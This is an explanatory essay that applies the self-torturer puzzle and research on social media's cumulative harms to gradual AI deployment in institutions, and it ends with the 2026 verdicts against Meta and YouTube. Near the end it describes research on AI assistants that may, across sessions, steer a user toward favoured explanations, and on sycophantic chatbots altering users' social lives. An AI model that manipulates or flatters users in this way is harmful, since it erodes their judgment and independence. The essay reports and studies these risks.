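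Under this rule, a company can't excuse a long series of deployments by saying that it never set a limit. But White applies the rule only if the person knew enough at the outset to plan for what was coming, and nothing relevant has changed since in a way they could not reasonably have foreseen. The self-torturer meets both conditions because he has tried the whole dial. An office that bought software to draft letters probably had no idea that the same supplier would offer to decide its claims six years later. Its early steps are therefore easier to excuse than those it took after the direction had become obvious.

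### Whether some of the steps are bad bargains

Several philosophers think the man has miscalculated. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, deny that Quinn's case gives any reason to revise the standard theory. They argue, as Kagan does about the torturers' victim, that some neighbouring settings must differ in pain, because the man's descriptions of the settings would have to change somewhere between 0 and 1,000.

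Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), agree, and add that limited senses don't remove the problem. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts misses most small changes, but if the voltage keeps rising, one tiny increase will flip the display from 0 to 1. They also suggest that a person might honestly report that no two neighbouring steps feel different because memory may blend the last sensation into the present one, so he always believes he felt the same a moment ago.

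Each step might still be worth taking, since $10,000 could outweigh a slight increase in pain. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, explains the standard theory's answer by comparing the dial with pollution. Economists assume that the first units of pollution bring more benefit than harm, that later units bring more harm than benefit, and that the best level is where one more unit's benefit equals its harm. The dial should have such a level too if each extra $10,000 is worth a little less than the one before.

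The table shows an invented example in which each turn adds one unit of suffering and the money is worth 20 times the square root of the number of payments.

| Setting | Value of the money | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 141 | 50 | +91 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| 200 | 283 | 200 | +83 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | −368 |

The best setting is 100. Turn 101 is the first to leave the person worse off, but only by about 0.0025 units, which nobody could feel. Stopping anywhere between 90 and 110 gives a result within about a quarter of a unit of the best. The exact limit therefore hardly matters, although having no limit is disastrous.

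Between settings 100 and 400, the man is better off than when he started, but each further turn makes him worse off. This range is awkward for anyone assessing AI, because a company that compared itself only with its condition before AI would see a benefit at setting 350 and carry on. It would need to know how large that benefit was and whether it was still growing.

Voorhoeve and Binmore describe a way to find the best setting. They ask the chooser, whom they call Alice, to put a price on each setting from the standpoint of setting 0. She might need $60,000 to give up the chance of moving to setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749. Setting 11 is therefore better than setting 749, and the best setting is the one with the highest price. She should price the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart, or she may slip back into comparing neighbours.

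Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the standard theory gives the wrong answer when someone faces a single choice. In their example, Barry has chronic back pain as bad as some middle setting of the dial. Researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't detect. Surely he may accept. But if his pain happens to match the setting just before the first bad bargain, the theory implies that he should refuse. Budolfson accepts that this is a real challenge, even for someone who believes there is a best setting.

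They also describe risks that have no best level. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The theory then seems to imply that a smoker with steady tastes should accept all of them or none, yet it seems sensible to smoke a few and then quit. The example is relevant to deployments that each carry a slight chance of an irreversible failure. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 and independent for each deployment, a thousand deployments would carry a 63% chance of at least one such failure.

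### Series that go wrong without a wrong step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is to judge the whole pattern of choices instead of looking for one bad step. They start from ordinary projects with no precise finishing point, such as writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon, the writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. The same is true of every article, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. Her failure would lie in the pattern of her afternoons, and it might be impossible to identify any one of them as the mistake.

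The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make a good sum of money and to live without much pain. Pursuing both requires him to stop at a sensible point, and permits him to refuse the money on a given occasion even though accepting would look better on that occasion alone. Barry does not face a series of choices, so he has no such reason to refuse.

White thinks this permission is too loose. If a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, it is hardly reasonable to stay at your desk typing an article you could just as easily finish at home, even though typing is the kind of thing the project needs. Tenenbaum and Raffman admit that the permission has limits but say little about where those limits lie. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson argues that their case against the standard theory fails for most vague projects and for the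 self-torturer. Elson worries that the puzzle may only be another version of the sorites, the paradox in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an institution might lose control without making any single bad decision. An inquiry would then find no such decision in the minutes and would have to judge the series of decisions as a whole. Somebody would also need to have been responsible for that series.

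Chrisoula Andreou connected this problem with environmental damage. In return for food, flights and air conditioning, people accept increases in greenhouse gases that are each negligible. Andreou argues that even a perfectly united group could wreck its surroundings by following its own understandable preferences. Most accounts of such damage instead blame a conflict of interest, in which everybody would like everybody else to cut back. An agreement among all AI companies, or all governments, would remove the pressure of competition but not this problem. Elson finds the same temptation in public policy, where a small rise in a country's aviation taxes may put some people out of work and make a negligible difference to the climate.

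In *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson summarises, Andreou allows people to keep their circular preferences but adds a ranking of broad categories, such as terrible and fantastic. On this view, it is irrational to end up in a poor category when a better one was available. Within the best category, the self-torturer must settle for some setting even though he would prefer the next one up. As Thoma (2024) puts it in *Preferences*, rationality may require people to choose against their preferences to avoid defeating themselves.

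Budolfson doubts that any of this advice would help a person who was wearing the device. Trying a pain for a few minutes doesn't tell you what it is like to live with it for years, or to be that rich and in that much pain. At setting 0 you can't know where the good settings are. Budolfson recommends going on until you can tell you have passed the best point, and then stopping.

That is good advice when going too far does little harm. Budolfson compares the dial with a game in which each extra day earns $10,000 until a secret number comes up, and staying a day too long costs only $100. In the table above, going ten settings too far also loses the chooser almost nothing. But the advice depends on the chooser noticing the overshoot soon after it happens. The device's pain becomes easier to notice as the dial goes up, whereas each step in the benefits office left fewer people who could have recognised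 a bad decision. A limit set beforehand may be in the wrong place, as Budolfson warns, but the people who set it could still recognise a bad decision.

### How people forget where they started

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. Every week he forgets the earlier weeks, believes an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He too ends up in agony, but it is hard to call him irrational. An organisation with high staff turnover is in a similar position. A director who arrives when the dial is at 600 has never worked at any other setting, and may sincerely regard 601 as a first small step.

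Experts can lose the starting point in this way across generations. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured decline from there, so the baseline fell as the stocks did. The essay is one page long and does not test this claim. Its best-known evidence is a story about a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that tangled his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly wanted scientists to treat such stories as data, since often nobody had recorded anything better.

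Frances Moore and colleagues measured a much faster shift in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They used more than two billion Twitter posts to compare how often people mentioned the weather with weekly temperatures in counties across the continental United States. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but less and less as those temperatures recurred over the following years. They seemed to base their sense of normal weather on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

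The researchers also scored the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still worsened it after people had stopped remarking on them, which suggests that people had got used to the weather but minded it just as much. Posts are an imperfect measure of what people remember, since some users may have kept quiet only because the heat was no longer news. Either way, a regulator that relied on complaints would have seen them fall while the problem continued. If people adjust to AI at a similar speed, the eight years of the benefits office would be long enough for them to forget the original arrangement.

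People can also overlook a slow loss even when they can see all the figures. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace the self-torturer's mistake to a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in experiments. When two options look alike in one respect, people ignore that respect and decide on the others. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience, and an employer treats a one-point difference as no difference. She picks the first applicant over the second and the second over the third, because of their experience. But when she compares the first with the third, the gap in intelligence is too big to ignore, and she picks the third if she cares most about intelligence. Tversky's subjects made circular choices like these, and when he told them so, they usually thought they had made a mistake.

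The shortcut saves effort and rarely does harm, but it is poorly suited to judging a series of AI deployments. Each deployment visibly saves money or time, while the number of people who can still do the work without AI hardly changes from one deployment to the next.

The way people present a record can make a slow change easier to see. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some people a continuous record, such as a town's average winter temperatures, and others a yes-or-no record of equivalent warming, such as whether the town's lake froze each winter. Across experiments with 799 participants, those who saw the yes-or-no record judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater. This effect is modest, since a random person from the yes-or-no group would give a higher rating than a random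 person from the other group about 61% of the time.

Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that this happened because yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. So the format corrected one misperception partly by introducing another. It could also miss a gradual decline in an office. If staff were asked every year whether anyone there could still decide a claim without the system, the answer would be yes until the last such person left. If they were asked whether at least ten people could, the first no would come while there was still time to train more.

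### What could stop the dial

A workable stopping rule needs a fixed baseline, and the evidence on memory suggests that somebody has to write it down at the beginning. The benefits office would have had to record how many staff could decide a claim unaided and how often a claimant's objection changed a decision, as well as the usual figures for speed and cost.

It also needs a limit that somebody sets before the steps begin. The limit can be rough, and people should be able to revise it as they learn more. Quinn and White offer a sensible test for revisions, which is that the reason must be something the people who set the limit could not have foreseen. A new way of checking the system's decisions might qualify, but the small size of the next step never would, since everyone knew from the start that the steps would be small.

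Finally, the limit has to be binding. The self-torturer can release himself from his own promise whenever he likes. A director who sets a limit for her own office can also waive it, and her successor may never hear of it. The rule is safer if it binds whoever holds the post and the power to waive it belongs to someone who gains nothing from the next step.

Suppose the ministry had ruled before step 1 that at least ten caseworkers must each decide fifty claims a year without the system, and that an outside auditor would block further handovers if fewer did. Ten is a somewhat arbitrary figure, like eight hours' sleep. The office could still have taken its first eight steps, including the retirement of twelve of its forty caseworkers, and kept most of the savings. At step 9, when the director proposed closing the training course, the auditor would have asked how the office planned to replace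 those ten caseworkers when they left.

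## Measuring what social media did to its users and to society

Social media is a real example of change through small steps over about twenty years. Companies such as Facebook, Twitter and TikTok kept adding features such as ranked feeds, share buttons and autoplaying videos, while people moved more of their news and friendships onto these platforms. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) put the number of active users in late 2025 at 5.24 billion, with a typical user spending more than two hours a day. Few of the changes seemed important when they arrived. Nobody had set a baseline for measuring their combined effect, so economists and psychologists have had to work it out afterwards, and they still disagree.

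### What a test of one change misses

Online companies normally try out a change in an A/B test. They give the new version to a random group of users, leave another group on the current version, and compare the two groups for a few days or weeks. A company can run every test honestly and still repeat the benefits office's mistake of comparing each version only with the one before it.

Suppose a platform makes fifty changes over five years, and each one eventually lowers people's well-being by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Among the users who have the change, 0.02 points of the loss appear within two weeks, and another 0.03 build up over the following year as they form new habits. The remaining 0.05 points spread from person to person, because friends post differently or arrange fewer meetings, and this part reaches everybody, including people who don't have the change. For simplicity,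 assume that the effects add up.

| Comparison, a year after the last change | Loss it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Fifty two-week tests, added together | 1 point |
| Today's users against users who stayed on the original version | 2.5 points |
| This society against a similar one that never had the changes | 5 points |

In practice, the company would not find even the first point. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need about 16 million users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.02 points, so its analysts would probably report no effect nearly every time. Detecting a loss of 2.5 points would take only about a thousand users in each group.

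Comparing other users with those who stayed on the original version still misses half the loss, because those who stayed also live in the changed society, with the same friends, classmates and newspapers as everyone else.

### Keeping some users on an old version

A holdout group is a set of users whom a company keeps on an old version of its service for a long time, so that it can measure the total effect of all later changes, including effects that appear slowly. Google used a closely related method to study ad blindness, in which people who have seen too many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. If Google adds ads to a page of search results, clicks rise at once, but users may take months to learn that the extra ads aren't worth looking at.

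In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described how they separated this learning from the immediate effect. They showed one group of users a changed set of ads for a long period while a control group saw the usual ones, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the first group had learned.

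That method measures the learning only at the end, so they also tracked it as it happened. Each day they showed the changed ads to a new group of users for that day only, and compared this group with the users who had been seeing the changed ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of pages, so a growing gap in their clicks showed how much long exposure had changed people's behaviour.

Users clicked less after seeing irrelevant ads or landing on poor pages, and more after good ones. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, which would have looked like a loss in a short test of revenue. At Pandora, an internet radio service, Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners and kept each listener at the same level for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to extra ads as a one-month experiment would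 have suggested.

Google and Pandora measured behaviour that affects their income. A social media company could also use a holdout to study well-being, by leaving a few thousand randomly chosen users on an old feed and surveying them every year. It would have to set the group up before making the changes, maintain outdated software, and accept that some of the group would leave. Outside researchers can't run such a holdout themselves, and they can't put today's users back on the Facebook of 2008.

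### Paying people to leave

Outside researchers can pay some people to stop using a platform and compare them with people who continue. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 2,900 people took part, including a comparison group. Those who deactivated watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it at less money, so some of them may previously have overestimated what it was worth to them.

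Two of the same researchers, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Some of the research team worked for Meta, but the company had no right to block the results.

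Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person who had left would feel better than a random person who had stayed about 52% of the time. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations, which was not significant at the team's preset threshold after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its own result with those of earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations from leaving Facebook.

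In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found that leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarisation, turnout or belief in the election's legitimacy. People who left Facebook were worse at recognising recent news, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and may have become slightly better at spotting misinformation. They also took less part in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online.

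These experiments are good evidence that leaving Facebook makes adults feel slightly better on average, but much weaker evidence about what Facebook did to society. A person who leaves for five weeks still has friends who use it and still lives in a country whose politicians campaign on it, and the researchers warn that removing a platform for everyone could have broader effects. People also rarely spent the time they saved away from their phones. Those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps, so the study compared Instagram mainly with its competitors rather than with life offline.

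### Turning the algorithm off, and on

Other experiments left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, part of the 2020 collaboration with Meta, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 20,000 users each from Facebook and Instagram. They gave some users a feed that listed the newest posts first and left the others with the algorithmic feed. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

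*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a similar result. The researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and detected no effect on eight measures of attitudes. Researchers also detected no effect on beliefs or opinions in another experiment in the series, which concerned reshared posts and is described in Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

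The platform kept changing during the research, which made its effects harder to measure. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, which reduced the untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm.

A deeper difficulty is that these people had already used the algorithm for years, so removing it shows the effect it still had on them in late 2020, which may differ from its effect when they first used it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers paid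 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

Among that quarter, people who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events, compared with those who did not switch. 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of the others. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off produced an estimated change of 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction but too small to distinguish from zero. Neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party.

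The accounts people chose to follow probably explain this. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept following them. After the experiment, even the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't.

The experiment did not directly test whether turning the algorithm off undoes the effects of turning it on, because the results for the two changes come from different people. The results are consistent with the effects not being undone. But users on the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they were slightly older and better educated. Although Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, these users may also have reacted differently for reasons nobody measured. A direct test would turn the algorithm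 on for a group of people and later turn it off for the same group.

If the explanation is right, a company that tests an off switch years after launch may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the product never affected its users. The off switch alone would also not return users to their earlier position, because someone would have to restore their old lists and perhaps their old opinions.

### When a whole college joined at once

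Researchers need to compare whole communities to detect effects that pass between people. Facebook's early history allowed such a comparison, because the site opened to Harvard students in 2004 and then reached other American colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates of its arrival with a large national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

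For instance, if depression rose by three percentage points at the first set of colleges and by one point at the second, the estimated effect of Facebook would be two points. This estimate assumes that, without Facebook, depression would have changed by about the same amount at both sets, which is not certain because Facebook opened to more selective colleges first.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports that depression rose by 9% and generalised anxiety disorder by 12%. These increases are relative, so a 9% rise would take a rate of 25 students in a hundred to about 27. Students also reported more often that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Further evidence from the study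 suggests that Facebook made students compare themselves unfavourably with others.

Because Facebook reached a whole college at once, this estimate includes harm to students who never joined and harm that users did to each other. It is somewhat larger than the pooled figure of 0.05 from the deactivation experiments, as one would expect if part of the harm is social. But the studies used different measures, and Facebook had no news feed in 2004, so we can't use the gap between the two figures to estimate the social part.

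The method also worked only while some colleges were still waiting for Facebook, and within a few years none were. It cannot measure effects that took a decade to develop or that reached the whole country at the same time.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Nobody can now observe an ordinary American college without Instagram or TikTok, but students can say what such a college would be worth to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked several hundred students, with real money at stake. They told the students that a computer would pick a sum to offer for giving up one of the apps for four weeks, and that only those who had said they would accept less would receive the offer. A student who asked for more than the app was worth to them could therefore miss an offer they would have been glad to take.

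The researchers put three situations to each user. The amounts are averages for four weeks.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| I quit and everyone else carries on | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| I quit, and the other participating students also get offers to quit | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| All participating students quit, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

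The first row uses the standard measure of a product's worth to its users, and both apps look valuable by it. The last row has the opposite sign, which means the average user would pay to lose the app if the other students lost it too.

We can reconcile the two by taking a campus without TikTok as zero. A student who uses TikTok while everyone else does is at −$24. Quitting alone would make that student $55 worse off, at −$79:

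value of using the app − value of being left out = −24 − (−79) = 55

Staying on TikTok is therefore sensible for each student, given what the others are doing, although students would on average be better off if nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$6 for a user and −$53 for someone who quits alone. An economist who looked only at the first row would miss the trap, because that row compares using the platform with quitting alone, and both are worse on average than nobody using it.

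About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for a general shutdown. People who didn't use the apps would pay more on average, and including them raised the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wanted to be rid of an app but stayed on it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group.

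Some of these answers might reflect a general dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people mostly use on their own. Students put a high value on keeping those apps, even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. But among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The offer also covered only fellow students, who made up about 60% of participants' friends on Instagram, and many participants doubted that the general shutdown would happen. The exact dollar amounts therefore deserve little weight, but the change of sign is harder to dismiss,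 especially for TikTok, where the average is further from zero.

The trap gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who don't have their product, because this can attract users even if the product doesn't improve. Bursztyn and colleagues mention Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out anyone in a chat who doesn't own an iPhone. A feature like this would make people use a platform more, so it would pass an A/B test that counts extra use as success.

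It also complicates blame. Each student who joins adds slightly to the pressure on the others, as each torturer adds one notch, and has much the same excuse, that their own contribution was small. The company has a weaker claim to that excuse because it chose the features and gained from all the students together.

### Small averages and the dispute over teenagers

Most of the experiments involved adults, while most of the public argument is about teenagers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who are among the best-known sceptics, used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of reasonable ways, so they looked at the whole range of results instead of picking one analysis. Teenagers who used more technology did report lower well-being, but the association was only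 slightly stronger than the one between regularly eating potatoes and lower well-being. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. He thinks averages like Orben and Przybylski's hide the problem because they combine social media with television and games, and girls with boys. He cites British data in which girls who spent five or more hours each weekday on social media were three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none. The overall correlation can still be small when the extreme groups differ this much, because most teenagers are in neither group.

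Haidt also points out that surveys compare teenagers who use social media heavily with others who use it lightly, often in the same schools. If friends stopped meeting in person once most of them had smartphones, a girl without one would have lost those meetings too. She and a heavy user would both be worse off than teenagers in 2005, but the correlation between social media use and well-being would not reflect the loss they shared.

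That is a good reason not to treat a small correlation as proof of a small total effect, but it doesn't show that the total effect is large. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book, replied that teenagers who are already struggling may turn to social media more. The timing of the decline is also weak evidence, because many other things changed in the 2010s.

The large deactivation experiment offers Haidt limited support. Allcott and colleagues found that women aged 18 to 24 accounted for most of the gain from leaving Instagram, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, and nobody under 18 took part. They also note that a different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about six times the effect of leaving Facebook. This comparison doesn't show that Facebook caused a sixth of the decline, because spending five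 weeks away from one app is very different from growing up with several.

Individual teenagers also differ a great deal. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) asked a group of adolescents six times a day for a week how they felt and whether they had used social media. After browsing other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse, and the rest felt no different. This was only a short-term association, but an average can hide such differences. An average loss of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everybody loses 0.05, or that one person in ten loses 0.5 and the others lose nothing. A regulator would have good reason to respond differently to the second case.

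The evidence so far suggests that Facebook harms its adult users slightly on average, and that it harmed students somewhat more when it first reached colleges. Greater harm to some teenagers is plausible but unproven. Social media companies have far better data than outside researchers, and some of Meta's internal research became public through lawsuits.

### From feeds to AI assistants

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) applied these lessons to AI. Its "trajectory neglect" thesis is that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In the main example, a user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation,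 so a reviewer would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, not as something they have observed.

Four features might make AI assistants more influential than social media feeds. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, while an assistant can write a new reply for the person reading it. An assistant can also infer a user's fears and relationships from what they say, while a feed must infer them from clicks. If the assistant has a memory, it can use these inferences in later conversations. And because people use the same assistant for work, health and personal problems, what it learns in one area can affect its advice in another.

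An assistant's memory might preserve an early influence after a user has changed the settings, as the list of followed accounts does on X. But each of these features can also make an assistant more helpful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that assistants have larger effects than feeds.

Direct evidence on AI assistants is still limited. Li and colleagues discuss a four-week experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and others, in which the type of chatbot people received had no significant effect on the outcomes. Participants who chose to use their chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been struggling already, as may teenagers who use social media heavily. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, in which using a sycophantic AI (one that agrees with users too readily) for three weeks affected where people sought advice and how satisfying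 they found their real-world social interactions.

AI assistants differ from social media most in how users affect one another. Someone who gives up an assistant doesn't lose touch with friends who keep theirs, so fear of missing out should do less to keep people using one. Private use of an assistant also probably affects other people less than posting on a feed does. If so, comparing users with a holdout group would capture more of the total effect than it does for social media.

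The pressure to use AI at work may be stronger than the pressure to join social media was on any campus. A firm that does without AI can lose clients to cheaper rivals, and a student who writes every essay unaided may get lower marks than classmates who use AI. Both would be in the same kind of trap as the TikTok users, but held there by competition rather than the fear of missing out. Experiments on individual workers would not detect this trap, or the effect on a profession when firms stop training juniors.

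Conversations with assistants are also harder for outsiders to inspect than public posts. The companies that run the assistants can study these conversations in bulk, as Anthropic has done with 1.5 million of them. Li and colleagues want companies to follow users over time, report which memory settings they tested, and give independent researchers controlled access. They accept that this could become surveillance, so they recommend collecting little data and keeping it briefly. They would ask for more evidence about a permanent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task.

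The social media studies measured people's moods, opinions and spending decisions. None measured human influence over an institution, which a study of gradual disempowerment would also need to measure. A benefits office could have contented staff and satisfied claimants even after everyone there had lost the ability to overrule the system.

Many institutions have an advantage over the researchers who studied Facebook because they have not yet handed over their most important decisions to AI. A government that plans to introduce an AI system in a hundred offices could randomly choose which offices get it first, and record beforehand how many staff in each office can decide a claim without help. It could then compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting, as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges. It would have to leave some offices without the system for years to measure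 effects that take that long to appear.

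## The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had harmed one woman, and how much they owed her. Economists who study social media, by contrast, can compare groups of thousands of users and report a small average effect.

The plaintiff, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 at the trial and testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the features she blamed: infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), videos that start by themselves, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She said these features had made her use the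 platforms compulsively, and that this led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on flaws in one's appearance.

The plaintiff concentrated on features because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Jurors therefore had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television, and its data showed that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos.

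The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours and found against both companies on 25 March, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, reported. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than the law required. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them:

1. Was YouTube negligent in how it designed or ran the platform?
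2. Was this negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did YouTube know, or should it have known, that the platform was probably dangerous for minors?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have given a warning or safety instructions?
7. Was the missing warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

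The first question covers the whole platform. YouTube kept changing while K.G.M. grew up, and it added Shorts only in 2020, when she was about 14. The jurors didn't have to say which change had harmed her or in which year the platform became dangerous. They also compared YouTube's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, rather than with its own previous version. An inquiry into the benefits office that asked similar questions could find fault with the eight years as a whole without identifying one bad step among the twelve.

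The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, divided the same way, so Meta owes $4.2 million in all and YouTube $1.8 million. The percentages divide responsibility only between these two companies, because Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* on damages lists only Meta and YouTube and requires their shares to add up to 100%. The jury didn't find that Meta had caused 70% of K.G.M.'s illness, since the form didn't include her home life or the two companies that settled.

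In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta appealed on 7 July. YouTube appealed six days later. No ruling on either appeal had been reported by early December. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* expects Section 230 to be a key issue, because the plaintiff's lawyers avoided it by treating the platforms as defective goods. In ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman warned that higher courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts.

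### What counts as a cause

During the trial, a Meta spokesperson said the jury only had to decide whether K.G.M.'s struggles "would have existed without Instagram", as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* reported. This is the legal "but-for" test, which is met if the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Each torturer in the no-difference argument makes a similar comparison when he asks what would happen if he alone held back.

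Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as something that a reasonable person would consider to have helped bring about the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The companion instruction on multiple causes, the Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, quotes a ruling that a defendant can't escape responsibility just because somebody else also contributed to the harm.

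California still uses the but-for test. The notes to the first instruction explain that its definition already includes the test, and judges can add a sentence telling jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. But "the same harm" is narrower than "struggles". If K.G.M. would have been depressed without Instagram, but less severely, then she would not have suffered the same harm without it.

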